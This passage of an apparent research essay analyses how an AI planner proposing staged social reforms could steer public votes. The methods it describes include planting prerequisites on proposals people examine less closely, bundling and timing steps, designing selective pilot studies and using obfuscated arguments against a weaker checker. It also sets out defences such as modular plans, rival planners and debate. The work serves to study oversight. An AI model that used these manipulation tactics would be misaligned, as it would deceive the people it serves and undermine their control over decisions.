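| Minimum reordering | Any ordering; can also drop redundant steps | 0.247 | 81.4% | 29.3 |
| Minimum reordering with new parameters | Also which objects a step uses, such as which lift | 0.249 | 47.8% | 58.8 |
| Grouping steps | Treats a group of steps as one unit | 0.339 | all | 44.0 |
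| Grouping and replacing steps | Also swaps in steps from outside the plan | 0.341 | all | 47.4 |

Searching for the best order of the given steps gained almost nothing over dropping the needless orderings. Islam and colleagues gave each failed run the value in the top row, which lowers the gains of the two reordering methods, but correcting for this would raise them by less than 0.01. They explain that reordering works within the plan's existing dependencies, while grouping and replacement change them.

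The contrast is smaller in Noor and Siddiqui's own tests, which covered 3,826 plans from 32 domains. Dropping needless orderings gave a flex of 0.20, minimum reordering 0.23, reordering with new parameters 0.25, and grouping with replacement 0.32. Reordering with new parameters did better than grouping with replacement in 11 of the domains. Noor and Siddiqui devised the replacement method and also co-wrote the larger comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

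Grouping accounts for nearly all of the gain and leaves every step as it was, so the figures don't quite show that a sequencer has to edit the content of a plan to get any real freedom. But flex overstates the benefit of grouping, as an example from Noor and Siddiqui illustrates. A lift on the third floor has to take one passenger from the second floor to the third and another from the first to the second. The plan has nine steps, and the ordinary methods cannot free any of them. After the lift has come down to the second floor, the other eight steps fall into two groups of four, one per passenger. Each group starts and ends with the lift on the second floor, so the groups can go in either order. This frees 16 of the 36 pairs and raises flex from 0 to 0.44, but the plan has only two possible orders.

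Suppose a second lift is waiting on the first floor. It can carry the second passenger in three steps, and the first lift then needs only four. The lifts don't interfere with each other, so the seven steps can go in 35 orders. Replacement produces far more real choice than grouping here, but only because there was a spare lift. Noor and Siddiqui say that a lack of spare resources is one reason replacement added so little on the benchmarks, where each of its two rounds improved about 11% of plans.

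Both methods change the sequencer's job when people vote on the stages. A group works only if all of its steps happen. A lift that stops halfway through its first group, for example, leaves the second passenger waiting. If people can reject any stage, a sequencer that relies on grouping has reason to put each group to a single vote, and so it decides which changes people must accept or reject together. Replacement changes the job further. Noor and Siddiqui's program gets its new steps from LAMA, an ordinary planning program. A sequencer that did the same would be a second planner, and any bias it had could affect the content of the changes as well as their order.

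### Prerequisites in the school example

The example of tutors (A), smaller classes (B) and the closure of schools (C) shows how a planner that wants C could use prerequisites to take back control. Without prerequisites, people adopt C only in the two orders that begin with A. The table shows what happens if the planner designs some of the changes to depend on the tutors:

| Prerequisites | Orders left | Orders in which people adopt C | Flex |
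|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C needs A | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| B needs A | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| B and C need A | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |

With both prerequisites in place, the sequencer can still choose between A, B, C and A, C, B, but people adopt C either way. Closure is now certain, compared with a one-in-three chance under a free lottery, so the planner regains its full leverage of 2/3 without controlling the order. Measuring leverage against a random draw from only the two remaining orders would miss this, because every draw would end in closure and the measured leverage would be zero. The random baseline has to include the orders that the disputed prerequisites rule out.

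If only C needs A, a random order leads to closure two times out of three, and the planner regains half of its leverage. A sequencer that identified the danger could still prevent closure by starting with smaller classes, but one that chose the order at random, or started with tutors because that seemed natural, might not.

The planner does just as well if only B depends on A. The proposal to close schools then has no prerequisites, so anyone who suspected that the planner wanted closure and checked that proposal line by line would find nothing wrong. The manipulation is in the prerequisite attached to the proposal for smaller classes, which the planner does not want and which people may therefore examine less closely.

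Flex is a poor guide to how much the sequencer's choice matters, because it measures how many pairs of steps can go in either order, not whether their order affects the outcome. Suppose that C has to come last for practical reasons and that A and B can go in either order. Flex is still 1/3 and there are still two possible orders, but this time the sequencer's choice determines the outcome. Putting tutors first leads to closure, while putting smaller classes first leads to smaller classes.

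The planner might not have to invent a prerequisite. Planning methods treat an ordering as necessary if the plan would miss its goal without it. Suppose the planner's stated goal is a town with tutors and no schools, and the sequencer agrees to respect that goal. A then has to come before C, because people will consent to closing the schools only after living with tutors. A also has to come before B, because people would no longer consent to tutors once classes were smaller. Both reasons are valid in planning theory, so an honest sequencer that removed every needless ordering would arrive at the same two orders as before. A sequencer should therefore protect only what each stage needs in order to work if people approve it, and not the goal of the whole plan.

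### Bundling, splitting and timing

The content of the steps can also fix their order without any explicit prerequisite. Suppose that the school roofs are unsafe and that repairs will keep pupils at home for a year. The planner can reasonably put the repairs and tutors into one package, since children at home need some way to learn. No responsible sequencer will delay the repairs, so the tutors come first too. An agenda setter in voting theory does much the same when she attaches her proposal to a matter with a real deadline. Letting the sequencer split packages would solve the problem, but the sequencer would then be deciding on content again.

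Splitting a change has a weaker effect. The planner could offer tutors for mathematics, reading and languages as three separate changes. If any one of them shifts opinion as A did, people adopt C whenever one of the three comes first. Under a random order, the chance of this rises from one in three to three in five. A sequencer could merge near-identical proposals before the draw, but these three subjects are different, and there may be honest reasons to introduce them one at a time.

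The planner's statements about time can have the same effect. In Bäckström's account, a plan says what to do and in what order, and a scheduler then gives each step an exact starting time, within limits such as deadlines and earliest possible starts. If tutors are ready now, teachers for smaller classes will take four years to train, and staff are entitled to five years' notice of closure, then any timetable that starts promptly has to start with the tutors. The sequencer could wait four years and start with smaller classes, but it would have to explain to parents why their children should have nothing in the meantime. The planner has some control over these figures, because it could have designed smaller classes around retired teachers who can start in the autumn.

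Bäckström notes that if no acceptable timetable exists, the usual response is to ask the planner for a new plan. He considers this resource-intensive and unsatisfactory, especially when the scheduler doesn't tell the planner what went wrong. If the planner favors certain future values, each request gives it another chance to design the steps, and feedback from the sequencer would reveal which orders the sequencer is trying to reach.

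### The size of the sequencer's say

One can compare the sequencer's part in a plan with the planner's by counting bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Ten stages that can go in any order have 3,628,800 possible orders, and choosing one takes about 22 bits. In the school example, choosing among the six possible orders would take about 2.6 bits without the two prerequisites, which reduce this to one bit.

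Choosing the steps takes more information than ordering them. If the planner could only pick from a fixed menu of about 2,050 steps, the average in Noor and Siddiqui's data, picking ten different steps would take about 88 bits, and their order would make up a fifth of the total. But nobody chooses social reforms from a fixed menu. A page of English prose contains at least a few thousand bits even after good compression, so ten one-page designs would contain about a thousand times as much information as their order. Most of that information is probably wording that makes no difference to anyone, but it still gives a planner a great many places to put a small dependency.

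A count of bits measures how many choices the sequencer has, but is a poor guide to how much those choices matter. Suppose that the three changes are part of a list of ten, that the other seven have no effect on opinion, and that the planner has made A a prerequisite for everything else. The sequencer can still choose among 362,880 orders, which preserves over 18 of its 22 bits, and flex is 0.8, far above the average for the benchmark plans. But A comes first in every order, so people always adopt C. Reporting that the sequencer was free to choose among more than 300,000 orders would therefore be accurate but misleadingly reassuring.

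Conversely, a small say over the order can be enough if it covers the right choice. In the original example, a sequencer can prevent closure just by not starting with A. Whoever checks the plan would therefore do better to ask which orderings affect later votes than to count how many are free.

### Telling a real prerequisite from a designed one

Planning researchers do not seem to have studied prerequisites that a planner inserts to get its way, presumably because their planners have no interest in who votes for what. One of their procedures could serve as a test all the same. Noor and Siddiqui use it to get rid of an ordering between two steps. Applied to the claim that smaller classes need tutors, it would go roughly as follows:

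1. Work out what the situation would be if everything else that comes before smaller classes had happened, but the tutors had not.
2. List what smaller classes are supposed to supply to the rest of the plan, and what they must leave intact.
3. Ask a planning program for other ways of getting from that situation to that result, at no greater cost.
4. If one of them fits into the plan and leaves more pairs free, use it.

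The claim that smaller classes need tutors would fail this test, because schools have long run small classes without AI. For the closure of schools, the test might well find no substitute for tutors, since televised lessons or teaching by parents probably couldn't match their cost and quality. If the sequencer removed the first prerequisite and kept the second, people would adopt C in two of the three remaining orders. The planner would lose half of its leverage, and most people would regard the remaining prerequisite as genuine.

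Finding an alternative that works shows that the prerequisite was unnecessary, but failing to find one doesn't show that it was necessary. Noor and Siddiqui prove that their procedure can miss a replacement, partly because it assumes that the new step will have the same neighbours as the old one and partly because the planning program may not find every solution. Failed searches will presumably be common when the planner is superhuman and the checker is not. Experiments on AI oversight can test how well weaker systems catch false claims by stronger ones.

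A planner can also design a stage so that it really does need the prerequisite. It might design smaller classes in which tutors do all the explaining and the teacher goes from child to child. The checker therefore has to ask whether the purpose of a stage requires the prerequisite, not just whether this design does. The test above does this in a way, since it keeps what the step supplies and discards how the step works. But the result then depends on who writes down the purpose. If the planner does, it can list "a smooth transition from tutoring" among the aims of smaller classes, which makes tutors a prerequisite again. It seems better for the people who asked for the reform to record what they want from it before they see any design.

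Cost is a further difficulty, because a planner that is very good at design could make the version that depends on tutors genuinely cheaper than any alternative the checker can find. Noor and Siddiqui's program would then keep the prerequisite, because it never accepts a replacement that raises the cost of the plan. A town might reasonably prefer to pay 10% more for smaller classes that it can introduce at any point. In such a case, the checker should work out how much more it would cost to do without the prerequisite, and the people who would pay should decide.

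Asking several planners for independent designs would help too. If only one of five designs makes smaller classes depend on tutors, that design at least needs an explanation. This helps less if the planners have learned the same habits from the same data.

All of these tests require the checker to do some planning, even though the split was meant to keep design and order apart. Using the checker's alternatives only as evidence partly solves this problem. For example, if the checker shows that smaller classes can work without tutors, the planner has to drop tutors as a prerequisite or defend the requirement in public. Nobody votes on the checker's own design, which limits what the checker can gain from any bias it has.

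### Requiring plans in modules

Instead of testing each prerequisite, people could refuse plans that contain any. The planner would have to submit modules, which are stages or small groups of stages that work in any order and even if people reject the others. In the school example, this would make all six orders possible again and return the chance of closure under a lottery to one in three. A proposal to close schools would also have to include its own arrangements for teaching the pupils, because it could not rely on an earlier proposal. People would then see in one document what they would lose and what they would get instead.

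The rule would need to limit module size, since a planner could otherwise put everything into one module. Larger modules also leave the sequencer fewer orders to choose from. Its choice carries about 22 bits with ten free stages, about 7 bits with five modules of two stages, and one bit with two modules of five stages.

The main drawback is that useful dependencies disappear. Each module has to carry its own supplies, as the second passenger needed their own lift, and a town may pay twice for things that two reforms could have shared. Noor and Siddiqui observe a related trade-off in their plans, where removing redundant steps can tighten the order because it leaves less slack. A planner under pressure to save money will therefore tend to produce plans with more prerequisites even if it has no leaning, which makes deliberately designed prerequisites harder to notice.

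How much a town would lose depends on the kind of problem. In Noor and Siddiqui's data, plans for woodworking have an average flex of 0.907 after needless orderings are removed. Plans for moving a robot's load of balls between rooms start at 0.017 and reach 0.713 when the program groups their steps, so a town would lose little there under a rule favouring modules. But plans for moving through a grid of locked rooms start at 0 and reach only 0.017 after grouping and replacement. Some social changes surely allow as little reordering as the locked rooms do. For example, a country cannot run a national health record before it has agreed on who may read it, and a strict rule would stop it from planning the two together.

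A softer rule might allow prerequisites between modules but require the planner to submit, for each prerequisite, the best version it can find that doesn't need it. People could then see what the prerequisite saves them. The rule relies on the planner making an honest effort on the version it likes less, so somebody would have to compare that version with designs from other sources.

Even perfect modules are independent only in how they work. Living with each change still affects people's opinions, and a rule about prerequisites doesn't alter that. The rule keeps the sequencer free to choose, but the sequencer still has to know which choice matters.

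## Theory of choosing an order on advice from one planner or several

A sequencer needs forecasts of where each order would lead and a standard for judging those outcomes. The standard is hard to choose because the order changes what people value. Most of the forecasts will come from the planner, so they are hard to trust.

### Whose values count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose actions can change the preferences of the people they serve. In the usual model, a single fixed function scores each step from one state to the next. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring function change with the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, so a step can score well by the standards a person has today and badly by those they will have next year. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action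 is best by the standards of every possible version of the person.

The school example is ambiguous in this sense. Suppose parents score the possible results as follows, with 0 for no change. The scores are invented but fit the votes in the example.

| Parents' values | Tutors, schools stay open | Tutors, schools close | Smaller classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | −10 | 2 |
| After living with tutors | 2 | 6 | −1 |
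| After living with smaller classes | −2 | −10 | 5 |

A sequencer that serves parents' present values will aim for tutors with open schools. The only order that leads there is closure first, then tutors, then smaller classes, because it makes parents use their one vote on closure while they still dislike it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that serving someone's initial values can change those values for the worse. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

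If the sequencer serves parents' later values instead, it will compare the results by how parents rate each one after living with it. Tutors without schools score 6, smaller classes 5, and tutors with schools 2. The sequencer therefore starts with tutors and the schools close, even though it isn't biased towards closure and nobody has deceived it. Carroll and colleagues think this standard places almost no limit on influence, because it ignores the values people held earlier. They see a similar incentive in the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

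Scoring each moment by the values people hold at that moment can still reward a system for changing those values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 because Bob does not yet want to be one, and each later step scores +100 because by then he does. The total over three steps is +100, so any system that plans at least that far ahead will convert him.

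A third standard is the values people would have had without the plan. If parents' views would have stayed the same, the sequencer chooses the order that serves their present values. But if private companies would have sold tutors to most families without the plan, parents might have come to want the schools closed anyway, and the sequencer closes them. The choice depends on a forecast of a world nobody will observe, and the planner is probably the best forecaster available. Carroll and colleagues add that this standard rules out helping people improve their values more than they would have anyway, which is part of the purpose of education and therapy.

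Their own most cautious proposal accepts a course of action only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the acceptable courses, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without being made worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. In the school example, no single order passes, because each result has at least one negative score in its column. But a coin toss passes if the sequencer first offers closure, which parents reject, and then tosses the coin to decide whether tutors or smaller classes come next. The average scores are then 2.5 by parents' values at the start, 0.5 by their values after tutors, and 1.5 by their values after smaller classes.

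This supports ruling out reckless orders and drawing lots among the rest, but the support is fragile. If parents who had lived with either reform scored the other at −10, no lottery over the orders would pass. The sequencer could not choose inaction instead, because parents adopt something in all six orders. It would have to refuse the whole plan, which requires more authority than choosing the order.

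Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any change to how preferences would have developed naturally, planning only one step ahead, and treating one set of values as correct. They conclude that all eight of their standards either err towards unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They don't treat this as a reason to give up, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

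### When a change of values is legitimate

A formal model of how influence works isn't enough to tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example fit other stories, and in some of them the influence looks desirable. For example, suppose the system gets Bob to take up swimming, which he dreads at first and later loves. The scores could be the same, yet many people would be glad that somebody had pushed him.

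Philosophers still disagree about what makes a change of values legitimate. One approach is to judge a change by how far people directed it themselves. Someone who joins a choir hoping to learn to love church music has a much larger part in the change than someone whose opinions drift because a company has tuned his news feed. By this test, the closure of the schools might be legitimate if parents knew, before they voted for tutors, that families who have tutors tend to stop wanting schools. It would be much harder to defend if only the planner knew, even if the order of changes and the votes were the same.

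The test is attractive because a sequencer could act on it, for instance by publishing how each order is likely to change people's opinions and letting them choose. One weakness is that a forecast that parents will come to favour closure may itself make closure seem inevitable. Another is that people don't start from uninfluenced values, since employers, politicians and advertisers have been shaping those values for years.

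It can also be wrong to prevent a change of values. Parents who find after five years with tutors that they no longer need schools may have learned something. Putting the vote on closure first denies them the chance to act on it, and even a well-intentioned sequencer could choose that order. Giving people a second vote would help, but it would also make closure more likely under a random order.

Parents may also care how they came to change their minds, regardless of where they end up. A parent could reasonably have no objection to ending up without schools but object to a machine leading her there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express such a preference directly, because its scoring functions apply to actions and states of the world but not to changes from one set of values to another. For this parent, taking the choice of order away from the planner has some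 value even if the result is the same.

### Relying on one planner's evidence

Suppose the sequencer has settled on a standard and wants to avoid orders that lead people to accept closure. It would like to start with tutors, which are cheap and ready, but only if having tutors would not change people's opinion of schools. The planner can investigate whether it would, but it wants the sequencer to approve this order.

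Economists call this a problem of persuasion, and the standard account is *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A sender chooses how to investigate a question, and a receiver sees the result and acts on it. The receiver is fully rational, knows the sender's motive and how the investigation works, and updates her beliefs correctly. In the paper's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge, but the same numbers apply to a planner advising the system that chooses the order.

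Say that an order is harmless with probability 0.3 and that the sequencer accepts it if the probability is at least 0.5. Without further evidence, it always refuses. If the planner ran a study that settled the matter, the sequencer would accept the 30 harmless orders in every 100. But the planner can do better with a less informative study, such as a two-year pilot that misses some of the slower shifts in opinion:

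| Out of 100 orders | Pass the pilot | Fail the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 harmless | 30 | 0 |
| 70 harmful | 30 | 40 |

Half of the orders that pass are harmless, which is just enough for the sequencer to accept them. It therefore accepts 60% of orders, even though it knows that 70% are harmful and that the planner designed the pilot to get as many accepted as possible. A planner that gained only from the harmful orders would choose the same pilot, because the sequencer accepts the orders that pass only if at least as many are harmless as harmful.

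Only the planner benefits from the pilot. The sequencer would be right 70 times in 100 if it refused every order. With the pilot, it is right about the 40 orders that fail and the 30 harmless ones that pass, which is also 70.

These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the planner chooses a study in the open and then cannot distort or conceal what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitment is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals expect researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who cannot commit in this way never gains more than one who can. So the planner can get an order accepted at most 60% of the time, as long as the sequencer reasons perfectly.

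A planner that hides its failures need not do worse against a sequencer that suspects it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows this in a model where the sender runs studies in private and reports only the results it likes to a receiver who does not know how many studies were run. The sender cannot fabricate results and can always run at least one study. If the receiver also has a response that the sender likes no better than any of those it is trying to bring about, then in some equilibrium the sender does as well as it would with full commitment. The sequencer's refusal is such a response, because the planner always wants a yes.

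Their worked example, adapted to the sequencer's numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose that after each study there is an even chance that the planner can run another. The planner uses a stricter study than the pilot, one that passes a harmful order only 3 times in 11 instead of 3 times in 7. It repeats this study as often as it can and reports a single pass if it gets one. The chance that a harmful order passes at least once is 3/7, so the sequencer again accepts 60% of orders. The sequencer's suspicion forces the planner to use a stricter study, but the planner offsets this by repeating it. Making the planner register its studies would therefore not necessarily reduce its influence over the sequencer.

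A stricter threshold lets the sequencer accept fewer harmful orders. If it requires a 0.9 probability that an order is harmless, the planner's best study can let through only one harmful order for every nine harmless ones. Per 100 orders, the sequencer then accepts the 30 harmless ones and about 3 harmful ones, so it decides correctly about 97% of the time. In this model the strict threshold doesn't lead the sequencer to reject any harmless orders, because the planner responds with better evidence. In practice, no study of public opinion may be precise enough to meet the threshold, and the sequencer would then reject harmless orders too. The sequencer also has to keep to its threshold when the planner shows it an order that is 60% likely to be harmless, which would have met its original standard.

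The sequencer could instead choose which study to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that their prosecutor fully controls what evidence is produced, and note that an unexpected witness could spoil his case. A five-year trial that the sequencer commissioned from somebody else could likewise undermine the case the planner makes from its pilot.

All this applies to evidence that the sequencer can verify, but much of what a planner says about people's values in ten years will be bare assertion, which economists call cheap talk. If the sequencer knows that the planner wants approval whatever the truth is, it learns nothing when the planner calls a change harmless, because the planner would say so either way. The sequencer therefore refuses, as it would have without the advice. This protects people from a planner with a known bias, but it also means ignoring forecasts that may be very good. If the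 sequencer wrongly believes that the planner is unbiased, people don't get that protection.

The greatest worry is that a real sequencer will not reason perfectly. If it mistakenly believes that the pilot catches every harmful order, the planner can shorten the pilot to a week so that every order passes, and the sequencer will accept them all. To calculate the right response to evidence, the sequencer also needs a list of the possible states of the world. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, which applies the model to persuasive AI, expects such a list to be practically impossible to write in most cases. A large capability gap makes both problems worse, since a planner may know of ways opinion could change that the sequencer has never considered.

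### Hearing from a second planner

Whether asking a second planner helps depends largely on what that planner wants. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth and have biases. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Hearing each expert once does not bring out the whole truth, but allowing rebuttals can. A sequencer that suspects one planner of favouring closing schools should therefore look for an adviser that wants to keep them open, even if that adviser is just as biased.

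Their experts advise on a single issue. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that with more than one issue, a decision maker can generally get two biased experts to reveal everything, however large their biases are. It does this by asking each expert only about matters on which that expert has no reason to mislead. Suppose that one planner wants the schools closed but doesn't care what a reform costs, while another wants to spend as much as possible but doesn't care about schools. The sequencer asks the first about costs and the second about the effect of tutors on opinion. If each planner's bias involves both issues, the sequencer can look for a combination of the issues on which it and that planner agree.

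Battaglini (1999), in an early draft of the article, uses a real case from the 1977 American debate on the Clean Air Act. Environmentalists supplied information on health and largely ignored jobs, while the car industry argued almost entirely about jobs. Congress learned a good deal from the two together. The draft also shows that the decision maker must know which way each expert leans, and that the leanings must not lie along the same line. The method would not work with two planners whose only interest is closure, one in favour and the other opposed.

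Advice about the order of changes raises a further difficulty, because the planner can gain by misreporting facts it doesn't otherwise care about. A planner that wants closure may not care about money itself, but if the sequencer tends to put cheap reforms first, the planner gains by understating the cost of tutors. A planner that foresees many steps ahead will have a stake in most of the questions the sequencer might ask, because almost any answer could affect what comes first. The sequencer may then have no questions left on which the planner is neutral. Battaglini's result is therefore most useful for plans whose parts are separate, but order matters least for those plans.

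Competition can also affect what evidence planners choose to produce. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that adding senders can leave the receiver knowing either more or less. It identifies the condition under which competing senders always reveal at least as much as they would acting together. Roughly, each sender must be able to supply, on its own, any further information that could come out. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), every sender can run any study, including one whose results are correlated with another sender's, and more competition then tends to bring out more information.

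In the pilot example, a rival that wants smaller classes has good reason to add evidence. An order that passes the pilot has an even chance of being harmless, so almost any bad news would lead the sequencer to refuse it. The rival could follow the same families for another three years and report which of the 60 apparently safe orders had changed people's minds after all. If both planners can run any study, and one wants acceptance as much as the other wants refusal, they stop adding evidence only when the sequencer knows which orders are harmless. The sequencer then accepts 30 orders in 100, all of them harmless.

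This argument fails if the rival can only run small surveys of its own or has no access to the families in the pilot. So it would be sensible to give every planner the same data and the same right to commission trials. A second planner that can only comment on the first one's summary adds much less.

Planners might instead each submit a complete order and compete to have it chosen. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals that each decide how much to reveal about the quality of their own proposal. As the number of rivals grows, each reveals more, and with infinitely many, each reveals everything. A vague but favourable impression may be enough to win against a few rivals, but among many, another planner will probably make a better impression, so a planner with a good proposal has to prove that it is good. This is a reason to have more than two planners,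 and unlike the case for random proposers, it does not depend on how the planners' leanings are spread.

### Debate between AI systems

Proposals for AI debate extend the idea of rebuttal to a judge who knows much less than the debaters. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest training two copies of an AI system to argue for opposing answers to a question, while a person decides which one has told the truth. They hope that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

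A sequencer can judge a planner's claim without checking all of it. Suppose a planner claims that no other order of its ten changes would leave people freer to change their minds later. The sequencer could hardly forecast where every order leads, but an opponent only has to name one better order, and the sequencer then compares the two. If the planner and the opponent disagree about where that order leads, they can narrow the dispute to a single stage, and then to a single claim about how people respond to that stage. If the opponent picks one half of the remaining argument to attack in each round, then after ten rounds the sequencer has about a thousandth of the original left to examine.

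Irving, Christiano and Amodei use complexity theory to compare advice from one adviser with a debate between two. A judge who can do only a feasible amount of checking and hears from one adviser can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class and includes questions of the form "is there a move such that, whatever the reply, there is a further move …". Choosing an order while people vote at each stage has this form.

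The result assumes perfect debaters. With real ones, a dishonest debater may split a false claim into many plausible-looking parts, so that even an honest opponent cannot find the mistake in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the mistake. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate moves on to that claim. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

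The most important condition is stability, which roughly means that tiny differences in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Forecasts of value change may well fail it. Suppose the claim "tutors will leave people's opinion of schools alone" rests on forty independent assumptions, all of which must hold. If each is 99% likely, the claim is 67% likely, and a sequencer with a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. At 98% each, the claim is only 45% likely and the sequencer rejects it. Hardly anyone can forecast parents' opinions five years ahead precisely enough to tell 98% from 99%.

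Debate is also better suited to questions about what will happen than about whose judgement counts. Two honest debaters could agree on every score in the table of parents' values and still disagree about which row the sequencer should use. They could explain the considerations clearly, but the people affected would then have to decide.

### Where competition fails

The simplest failure is that the planners want the same order, which can happen even if they want different futures. One planner may want the schools closed, while another wants every child to have a tutor and doesn't mind what happens to the schools. Starting with tutors suits them both. A sequencer that chose these two because they disagree about whether schools should close would have two advisers who agree on the order. Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee doesn't help here, since planners who act together to get the order accepted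 would stop at the two-year pilot. It would make more sense to select planners by the order they recommend than by the outcome they say they prefer.

Planners can also disagree about the order without exposing each other's methods. Suppose one planner starts with tutors to prepare people for closure, and a competitor starts with smaller classes to turn people against tutors permanently. If either explains to the sequencer how an early change can shift later votes, the sequencer will look for the same method in that planner's own plan, so both may prefer to argue about costs. They can do this without coordinating, although planners that can coordinate have more ways to hide information from the sequencer. A critic that submits no plan has less to lose by explaining the method, so a panel should probably include one.

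The sequencer may be unable to follow the dispute between planners. By contrast, Krishna and Morgan's decision maker and Gentzkow and Kamenica's receivers understand perfectly what each expert's statement implies. If the sequencer cannot tell a sound rebuttal from a merely fluent one, a second planner gives it another persuasive argument but no way to choose between them. It might then judge the arguments by their confidence or style, which a superhuman planner can presumably produce at will.

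Some errors would remain even with a good judge, and how much they matter depends on the use. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research assistant honest. One condition is that the setting can tolerate some mistakes. A research assistant does thousands of small tasks, so a few bad answers may do little damage. But a town chooses the order of its school reforms only once, and if it wrongly starts with tutors, it may no longer want to undo the mistake by the time it could recognise it.

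## Experiments and institutions in which order changed what people chose

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested in the laboratory whether controlling a group's agenda lets someone control its decisions. The historical evidence is looser. Some legislatures leave the scheduling of bills to a body that does not write them, and some governments have sequenced reforms so that early ones build support for later ones. None of these cases involves an AI planner, but they show how people respond to an order that someone chose deliberately.

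### Committees that followed somebody's agenda

In the best-known case, members of a large flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Michael Levine and Charles Plott were members with views about the fleet, and they were able to shape the agenda. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (Levine and Plott, 1977) describes how they designed the agenda to produce the kind of fleet they wanted, which the club then chose.

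Nobody can compare a few hundred fleets two at a time in one evening. An agenda of this kind is therefore a series of questions, each of which eliminates some of the options. A small example with invented figures shows why the order of the questions matters:

| Share of members | Ranking of fleets, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | small planes, mixed, large planes |
| 35% | large planes, mixed, small planes |
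| 25% | mixed, small planes, large planes |

The mixed fleet is the Condorcet winner because it beats small planes by 60 to 40 and large planes by 65 to 35. Suppose the chair asks two questions, and members answer each in the way that keeps their favourite fleet available. If she first asks whether the fleet should include any large planes, 60% say yes. She then asks whether all the planes should be the same size, and 65% say no, so the club buys a mixed fleet. If she asks the same questions in the opposite order, 75% want planes of one size, and 65% then choose small ones.

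The trick depends on knowing how people vote, and an agenda setter who misjudged the members could get the opposite of what she planned. If members instead vote to eliminate their least favourite fleet, everyone says no to planes of one size. The order that produced small planes then produces a mixed fleet, and the other order produces small planes.

One meeting is also weak evidence, because the club might have chosen the same fleet under any agenda. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory committees whose members earned different amounts depending on what the group chose. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that controlling only the agenda appears to be enough, within some range of circumstances, to control a group's decision. They say they do not know the limits of that range or exactly which principles explain the influence.

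These early experiments severely restricted conversation, and according to several theories, agenda influence would fade if members could talk. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, using an experiment that encouraged discussion. The agenda was still the main factor in what the group chose. This suggests that public debate alone may not protect people from a planner's chosen order, although a laboratory group has much less time to work out what is happening than the residents of a town.

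A later experiment gave the designer more controls. In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (2017), ten people had to choose one of fifteen options. An administrator who knew only part of what they wanted could divide them into two subcommittees, choose the members and chairs, and decide which options each subcommittee considered. He could not alter the options or pay anyone. After the subcommittees chose, the whole group voted between their two choices. The groups tended to choose the administrator's target, and participants thought the procedure was fair.

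The participants did not know what the administrator wanted, and Plott and Merlob suggest that this kind of manipulation may require such ignorance. They did not test what happens when participants find out. Their administrator also decided who would choose and from which options, which is much more than a sequencer would control. The experiment is better evidence that people can sincerely approve of a rigged process than it is evidence of how much order matters.

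### An experiment on order alone

*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) reports the closest laboratory test of the power to set an order. Groups of three people voted on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two, and everyone knew these payoffs. Any number of the proposals could pass, and if all three did, each member gained two points. In some sessions, one of the three members acted as chair and set the order. In others, a computer drew it at random.

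In theory, a chair who can only rearrange the proposals has no leverage if all three members care only about their own points. Two of them lose from the last proposal, so it fails. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to support an earlier proposal in the hope of a favour in return, and every proposal fails whatever the order.

In practice, people did trade favours, even though they could not talk or make binding promises. The study used data from 225 students in Konstanz, who played twelve rounds with changing partners. The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that cost them points:

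| Who set the order, and how members voted | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, secret ballot | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair, secret ballot | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Computer, open ballot | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair, open ballot | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Members supported early proposals because they hoped for support later, but nobody could gain by supporting the last one. Most chairs seem to have understood this. They put their own proposal first 61% of the time and last 8% of the time, and the share who put it first rose as they gained experience.

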